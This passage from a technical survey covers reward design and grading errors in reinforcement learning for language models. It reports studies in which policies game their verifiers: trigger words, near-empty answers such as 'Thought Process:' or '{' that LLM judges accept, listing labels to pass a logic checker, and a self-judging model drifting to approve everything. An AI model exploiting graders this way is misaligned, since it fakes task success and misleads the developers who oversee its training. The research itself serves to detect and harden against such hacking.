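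The weights did not appear to help in a test of rubric design. The full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because models struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write are often irrelevant.

### Checklists compared with reward models

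A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) created checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. Small models answered each instruction with varying success, and a 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each a weight. The large model also judged the answers, scoring each one 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. For items that a program could check, such as a required word, they averaged the program's result with the large model's score.

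They sampled two answers to each instruction, labelled the one with the higher checklist score as preferred, and trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. They repeated the procedure with scores from two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the judge alone.

| Test | Before training | Judge alone | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklist |
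|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints a program can check) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved all five scores, but the paper's title is too broad because they were best only on the three tests of detailed instructions. Skywork was slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also reports that policies trained with a strong reward model beat checklist-trained ones on chat and creative writing. That comparison used models released by other groups, so differences in their training could explain some of the gap.

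The reward models were also better than the checklists at picking the preferred answer on RewardBench, a standard test of graders. As with the fine-tuned mathematics verifier in the previous section, accuracy on a fixed test did not predict a grader's usefulness in training. Policies can game checklists too. In early experiments, they sometimes gave an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly.

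### Why partial credit helps

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested checklists in online reinforcement learning at the AI company Cohere. Their method, Soft-RLVR, splits an instruction into requirements that each test one thing. The reward is the fraction of requirements that the judge marks as met. In the paper's example, a user requests two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and "Happy reading!" at the end. A complete answer earns 1.0, one that omits the books' authors earns 0.8, and a remark about preferring science fiction earns 0.

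Partial credit is most useful when almost every answer would fail a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the policy meets each of five requirements half the time, independently. Only one answer in 32 meets all five, so a group of eight has no complete answer 78% of the time. A pass-or-fail reward gives every answer in those groups the same score, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. With partial credit, all eight scores match less than 0.1% of the time, so nearly every prompt produces an update.

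But the update may reinforce an incomplete answer. If seven answers earn 0.4 and one earns 0.8, the best one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight graded pass or fail. The update then reinforces leaving out the author names along with everything the answer got right.

### When a checklist is more accurate than a single verdict

Dash and colleagues analysed when a checklist brings the update closer to the one a perfect pass-or-fail grader would produce. An answer that fails at least one requirement should get a strict reward of 0. If a judge reading the whole response correctly rejects such an answer with probability q, it gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − q, so the expected squared error is also 1 − q.

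Now suppose a judge marks K requirements separately, and the answer meets a share s of them. The judge recognizes a met requirement with probability p′ and an unmet one with probability q′. The average reward is

$$m = s\,p' + (1-s)(1-q')$$

If the judge's errors on different requirements are independent, the expected squared error is at most m² + 1/(4K). Increasing the number of requirements, K, shrinks the second term, which comes from random errors, but not the first, which comes from partial credit.

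The measured values for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B are q = 0.662, p′ = 0.873 and q′ = 0.717. The whole-response judge therefore has an error of 0.338 on failing answers. By the strict standard, the checklist does slightly better when an answer meets two of five requirements, where m is 0.519 and its error is at most 0.32. It does much worse on a near miss that meets four of five, where m is 0.755 and its error is at least 0.57.

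The checklist does much better on complete answers. When the judge checked requirements one at a time, it recognized 87% of those that were met, but when it read complete answers whole, it accepted only 48%. The second figure is low partly because the judge and IFEval's rules can disagree about meaning. If a user asks for science fiction, for instance, a judge might reject *1984* as political fiction, while the rules would check only the format.

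### What Soft-RLVR achieved

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on 56,339 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and one of two GPT-OSS models judged the answers. A program could have checked the constraints in these prompts, but the team used one only for comparison runs. They used IFEval, which relies on the same kind of program, as an independent grader.

Training with checklist grading raised the IFEval score from 73.9% to 84.2% with the 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with the 120-billion-parameter one. Training with the program reached 88.9%, so both judges achieved most of the program's gain. The checklist helped the smaller judge, which reached only 80.8% with whole-response verdicts. With the larger judge, whole-response verdicts did slightly better than the checklist, at 85.6%. This fits the analysis's prediction that splitting up the judgment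 helps most when the whole-response verdict is unreliable.

Shorter runs of 200 steps measured the effects of the checklist and the judge separately:

| Source of the checklist | IFEval with 20B judge (%) | IFEval with 120B judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The dataset's true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

With the smaller judge, replacing the policy's own checklists with the true constraints added 10.8 points, while switching to the larger judge and keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists added only 1.6. But training did not help when the judge was too weak. The score stayed at 73.8% when a frozen copy of the untrained policy judged answers against DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

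### When the policy marks its own answers

Using one model as both policy and judge, as DeepSeek-V4's developers did, saves memory and avoids needing a stronger judge. In Soft-SVeRL, a version by Dash and colleagues, the model's weights change during training, so its standards as a judge can change too. The model can raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving more answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish between the two.

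Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge drifting towards answering "yes" to every item. The frozen copy was also a poor judge, but training with it left the score almost unchanged over 200 steps. This suggests that the shared weights caused the drop, although the runs differed in length.

As a remedy, they trained the model to judge examples with known labels, then added recent answers on which its repeated votes agreed strongly. They also penalized "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one requirement. With labelled examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty, the score reached 74.8% after 100 steps. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding recent answers to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three to 77.0%. The runs with separate judges lasted 500 steps, so the final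 scores aren't comparable. The shorter runs also relied on labelled examples, which a developer may not have for a new kind of task.

### What developers disclose about their training mix

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with exact checks for the rest worked better than either reward alone. The most detailed public account of such a mix is *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI. It lists the reinforcement learning prompts for Think, a reasoning model, and Instruct, a model that answers without long reasoning.

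| Type of prompt | Verifier | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with precise constraints | Program | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
| Mathematics | Answer-matching rule | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Code | Test cases | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| General chat | LLM judge | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |

The judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, scored each chat answer from 0 to 1 for overall quality, using a reference answer where one existed. The prompts without a reference answer seem to be those from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. WildChat prompts make up 7% of the Think prompts and 11% of the Instruct prompts.

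These percentages don't show how much each verifier influenced the model. The Olmo developers discarded groups in which every answer got the same reward. Pass-or-fail checks produce such ties more often than a judge's fractional scores do, so judged prompts probably made up a larger share of the updates than of the dataset. But Olmo 3 didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so small differences between a judge's scores produced only small updates.

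Mistral's report on its small open models, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes two stages of reinforcement learning for the reasoning versions. The first stage covers mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The second covers general chat, instruction following and open-ended reasoning. In the second stage, an LLM judge grades responses against a rubric, and the reward is the fraction of criteria met. Mistral found that this stage maintained or sometimes improved scores on technical tests. It doesn't disclose how many prompts or training steps each stage used.

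Other developers combine the two kinds of reward in similar ways. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on all tasks in one reinforcement learning stage, using rules to grade reasoning and agent tasks and prompt-specific rubrics to grade general ones. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ant Group's Ling 2.0 family of models, describes rubrics for writing, translation and emotional dialogue, and a system that also runs rule-based checks. All of these models have openly available weights, and their reports do not show what mix of rewards OpenAI used for o3.

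## How grading errors change what the model learns

Rule checkers, judges and rubrics all give some answers the wrong reward. The effect on the policy depends less on how often this happens than on whether the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn. Random errors mostly slow training. If the same trick earns an undeserved reward every time, training can stall or even destroy a skill the model already had.

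### Random errors weaken the training signal

Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, and suppose that errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one with probability a. The difference between their average rewards is

$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If a wrong answer earns an average reward of a and a correct one earns a + J, then J is the grader's Youden's index. When the policy gets a share p of its answers right, its average reward is a + Jp. On average, a correct answer beats that by J(1 − p), and a wrong one falls short of it by Jp. With a perfect verifier, these figures would be 1 − p and p. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J, which shrinks it but doesn't change its direction as long as J is positive. At J = 0, right and wrong answers earn the same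 on average, so training favours neither. Below zero, wrong answers earn more and the policy gets worse.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is then

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + Jp$$

Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH. A rule checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its J is 1 − 0 − 0.104, or about 0.90. A language-model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. If those errors were random, the formula would give the following advantage gaps in a large group, as a share of the gap with a perfect verifier:

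| Verifier | J | Policy gets 10% right | Policy gets 50% right | Policy gets 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0.90 | 94% | 90% | 68% |
| Language-model verifier | 0.50 | 31% | 51% | 37% |

The language-model verifier does worst on hard questions, where there are many wrong answers for it to accept. When the policy gets 10% of its answers right, 78% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. Training still pushes the policy toward correct answers, because the verifier accepts 84% of correct answers and only 34% of wrong ones. The rule checker does worst on easy questions, where there are many correct answers for it to reject.

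Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit-test verdicts. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
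| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The change around J = 0 is abrupt, as the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that when J is above 0, random errors slow learning but don't change the accuracy the model eventually reaches. Training with a J of 0.5 would then take about twice as many steps as training without errors, but reach the same accuracy. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the runs with random errors were still less accurate when they ended.

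*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more compute closes the gap by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with increasing numbers of rollouts per prompt. The gap in accuracy persisted, and the returns to extra compute diminished sharply. More rollouts aren't the same as more training steps, so the theory could still be right. But longer training has a limit when developers penalize drift from a reference model, as many do. The analysis by Rad and colleagues shows that the policy then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

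The two studies also differ on which kind of error is worse. At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives in the Python experiment, but less on GSM8K. The formula above may explain why. For the same J, false positives leave a smaller gap than false negatives when the policy gets less than half of its answers right, and a larger gap when it gets more than half right. The Python policies never solved more than 21% of the validation problems. If the GSM8K policies usually solved more than half of theirs, both results fit the formula.

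### Why a repeatable trick spreads

Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, but the verifier accepts one. That answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If the verifier's errors are random, they favour unrelated answers, and their effects largely cancel over many steps. But if it always accepts answers that contain a certain word, every such update reinforces that word.

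The trick can be rare at first. If 2% of the policy's answers contain the word, and the verifier makes no other errors, its false-positive rate is about 2% and its J is 0.98, better than that of the rule checker above. But about 15% of groups of eight will include at least one answer with the word, and on questions that the policy can't solve, only answers with the word are rewarded. The false-positive rate rises as the word becomes more common. Once every answer contains the word, the verifier accepts everything, J is zero, and all answers in a group get the same reward.

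J measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of J later. It can change even if the policy doesn't learn to exploit the grader, because stronger models write more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

False negatives tied to a feature of the answer are usually less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid that feature. This wastes some training time, but correct answers without the feature still receive rewards.

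### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested these patterns by adding errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always tell whether an answer was really correct. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Olmo 3 7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts for each. They then measured accuracy on 500 further questions:

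| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Olmo 3 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
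| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe the random errors and the LaTeX error as delays, since training was slower but ended at a similar level. That description doesn't fit one of the Olmo runs well, because it finished 13.5 points behind. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" caused a plateau, in which the policy improved but stopped well short of what it could have learned, and accepting "python" caused a collapse. With the near misses, the false-positive rate was almost 100% by about step 50, which left the policy little to learn from.

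The two words had different effects because only "python" changed how the policy worked out its answers. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did the arithmetic properly. With "python", the false reward reinforced a whole way of answering that was useless for the task. The policy wrote something resembling a Python program and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

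To predict which triggers would be harmful, the researchers defined a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that the answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

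| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign, but it was rarer, and ordinary rewards for correct answers eliminated it before the false reward could make it common. The two triggers with positive values became more common along with good answers and caused plateaus.

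Overall error rates did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse policy, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate close to 100% but only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, while Olmo continued in English and added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

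To learn to exploit a trigger, the policy also has to produce it during training and earn enough reward from it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted "python" only half of the time, the base models didn't exploit it either, since correct answers earned the reward more reliably. The main results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same three outcomes. The researchers planted these errors in a simple arithmetic task, so the experiment can't show how often real verifiers have similar weaknesses.

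### Leaky unit tests that the policy did not exploit

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied naturally occurring grading errors. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project added about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained one set of policies on the original tests and another on the extra tests. Both sets used the same 250 exercises, random seeds and starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and each had five runs of 400 steps. Before seeing the results, Zhang chose the main comparisons and set 1.5 points as the margin for a meaningful difference.

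The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. When the extra tests were used to grade both sets of policies on new exercises, those trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the training score without measurably harming the policies. A small loss remains possible, because a gap of less than 1.5 points would often go undetected in runs this size.

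Zhang checked every false positive, meaning every program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and just under half were really wrong. The rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as faults in those tests. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs were false positives, so the update favoured only those programs. But false positives stayed at about 15% of the rewarded answers throughout training. They did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although the runs could have missed a modest rise for one of the models.

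A likely reason is that the errors had little in common. Each weak test suite missed particular mistakes on one exercise, and a program that exploits a gap in one suite is no use on the next exercise. On the exercise with the largest persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that training reinforced existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. Correct and wrong programs that both passed also got the same advantage, so the update did not favour the wrong ones. These findings apply to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find a weakness that the suites share.

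### A logic checker that the policy did exploit

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shared weakness in another exact check. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker runs the rule and compares the resulting labels with the real ones. A model can pass without finding any rule, by listing answers such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound".

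The researchers built a second checker that renames the trains before it runs the rule, so that a real rule still works but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

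Released models also took the shortcut. On 1,000 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took it 368 times and the larger GPT-5 took it 4 times. GPT-5 mini's count rose from 0 at its lowest reasoning effort to more than 80 at its highest. Olmo 3 32B never took the shortcut, but Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, took it 13 times. The models that Helff and colleagues believed had no RLVR training never took it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because the models differ in many ways and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models.

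An exact check does not prevent hacking if one wrong method passes on every task. Zhang's unit tests and the logic checker are both exact checks, and both accept wrong answers, but only the logic checker accepts the same shortcut, listing the labels, on every train task. Each reward for that shortcut therefore makes the model more likely to use it on the other tasks. The fine-tuned mathematics verifier that accepted "{" had the same weakness, as do language-model judges that accept empty answers.

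### When accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out mathematically when this kind of growth occurs. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let G be the correct answers, H the wrong answers that the verifier accepts and N the answers that it rejects. For each group, let s be the direction in which changing the model's weights raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, with a length that reflects how fast. If h is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then h grows exactly when

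$$(s_H - s_G) \cdot (s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. In the train tasks, for example, learning to get the labels right might make listing them even more likely than stating a rule. The second term is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it increases with h, so the reward pushes the policy harder towards accepted errors as the policy produces more of them. Growth isn't inevitable, though, because the first term can be negative and outweigh the second.

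Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can't detect wrong answers that the grader accepted from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, answers and rewards, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The developer needs other information about correctness, such as the extra tests Zhang used to detect the inflated reward or the renamed trains Helff and colleagues used.

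### The dispute over noisy rewards

Some papers report that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others report that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found that most of this disagreement disappears when they separate the kinds of error.

The optimistic results mostly involve random errors. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. When they flipped 50%, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

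The pessimistic results involve wrong reference answers that the model itself had produced. Whenever such a question comes up, the verifier rejects the correct answer and rewards a mistake that the policy is prone to make. Across five mathematics tests, this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong. Of the supposedly wrong references, 16.4% turned out to be correct. The policy also became less likely than the untrained model to find a correct answer when given several attempts.

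Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of grading errors determines the kind of damage they do, and their frequency determines the amount. Random errors mostly delay learning. Errors tied to particular questions, which the policy can't learn to exploit across questions, lower accuracy gradually or do little harm. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus and collapses.

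This explains most of the conflicting results, but random errors can still do serious harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4. In one study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments for *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026), a method that estimates the error rates and corrects the update for them. Gupta and Joshi think the training set-up explains part of that loss, since restoring GRPO's usual clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

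J can also overestimate how useful a real judge will be in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. A judge that is right 81% of the time on both correct and wrong answers has a J of 0.62, so training should have helped if its errors were random. The judges' errors probably followed patterns that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

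### Gains from random rewards

Much of this evidence should be read with caution, because a model's accuracy can rise even when its rewards are random. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they shouldn't have taught the model anything about mathematics.

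The gains were small or negative for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and they largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping amplifies habits the model already has, including a useful habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test with questions the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Other researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and report gains on some models outside the Qwen family, so the cause remains in dispute.

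Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The results from Egashira and colleagues are less exposed to this problem, because their arithmetic questions were newly generated and Olmo and Qwen had the same outcomes. Helff and colleagues trained only Olmo. For older mathematics tests, Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a training run with random rewards. If that run also improves the score, the improvement can't be credited to the verifier.

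## Empty answers that language-model judges accept

Some language-model judges accept an answer with no content, such as a single colon, even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found this problem when one of their own training runs failed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

### A policy that stopped answering

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions taken from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge that compared each answer with a reference. During training the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small penalty for drift. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the others with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers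 correct, so the run would have looked very successful from the reward alone.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty answers on a range of judges to find out how common the weakness was. The ten were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English phrases that usually open a solution, and the word "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each of about 18,000 questions from five test sets, a judge received the question, its reference answer and one of the ten in place of a solution. Because none of the ten answers a question, every acceptance is a false positive. The prompt for the general-purpose judges even included an instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

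| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one string on one test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | 1.1 | 11.5 |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the best judges of late 2026. But it shows that a judge's average across the strings can hide a serious weakness, since a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier rejected most of the strings nearly every time, but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME questions.

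High accuracy on ordinary answers did not mean that a judge would reject empty ones, either. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders much better than General-Verifier did (kappa of 0.88 versus 0.70), but it accepted the empty answers about seven times as often.

### Why a judge might accept an empty answer

Larger judges sometimes accepted more empty answers than smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more than those with 7 and 14 billion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with human judgments.

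Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and then compares its own solution, rather than the policy's answer, with the reference. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a test set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation. Removing the question is also impractical when the judge needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

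Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, though its rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Training a judge to reject known strings

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on examples of empty answers. They started with the 160,000 judged answers used to train the *Crossing the Reward Bridge* verifier and picked 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task without solving anything. They labelled all 20,000 sentences wrong, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. They call these models Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs.

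The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the ten test strings 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one string on any one test set. None of the ten had appeared in its training data. It also judged real answers as well as before, with a kappa of 0.90 against human graders. Most of the improvement came from training on the original 160,000 examples, which lowered the acceptance rate from 12.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B to 1.1%. The extra examples lowered it from 1.1% to 0.1%.

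Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges offline only and did not report training a policy against them, which leaves a serious gap.

Gupta and Joshi describe another study that did test a hardened judge during training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on strings known to fool it. The average number of false positives in a run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets happened again. But the hardened judges still accepted newly found strings 8.75% to 31% of the time, so it is useful to know which of a judge's remaining flaws a policy is likely to find.

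### Exposure

A policy can't learn from a flaw it never triggers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a measurement that developers can make before training. They call it exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p̂ is its probability of writing a given kind of empty answer, and FPR is the share of those empty answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards for that kind of answer in an early step. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them are "{", and the judge accepts "{" half of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 2.56. A string that the judge always accepts but that makes up only 0.2% of the policy's answers has an exposure of 0.51. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would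 first exploit the kind of empty answer with the highest exposure.

The researchers studied 14 patterns, including lone symbols, gibberish, opening phrases and bare claims that the answer is correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, about 70 times too rarely for any pattern to reach the lowest exposure at which exploitation began in the experiments. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of these with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

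Then they ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward. The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard questions, and the three versions of the policy. Another nine tested the other three judges on hard questions, and three were controls with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-out questions twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

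The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent in only 2. Acceptance rate alone still separated exploited patterns from the rest fairly well. Given a random exploited pattern and a random unexploited one, it ranks the exploited one higher 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. The main advantage of exposure is in predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first.

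The measure also helps explain why the verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned became easier to hack even though it became more accurate. Fine-tuning had raised the rate at which it accepted "{" as an answer from 13% to 63%.

### Tests where the two factors disagree

Planting 14 patterns at once is a heavy intervention, so Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. Three of the runs appear below, and the other three repeated the same pairs with similar results.

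| Judge | Planted answer | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims authority and says the answer is correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Says the answer is correct, with no working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
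| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Says the answer is correct, with no working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| | Poses as a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. In the first two pairs, the judge accepted that pattern less often than the other one, and in the third pair, the policy produced it less often.

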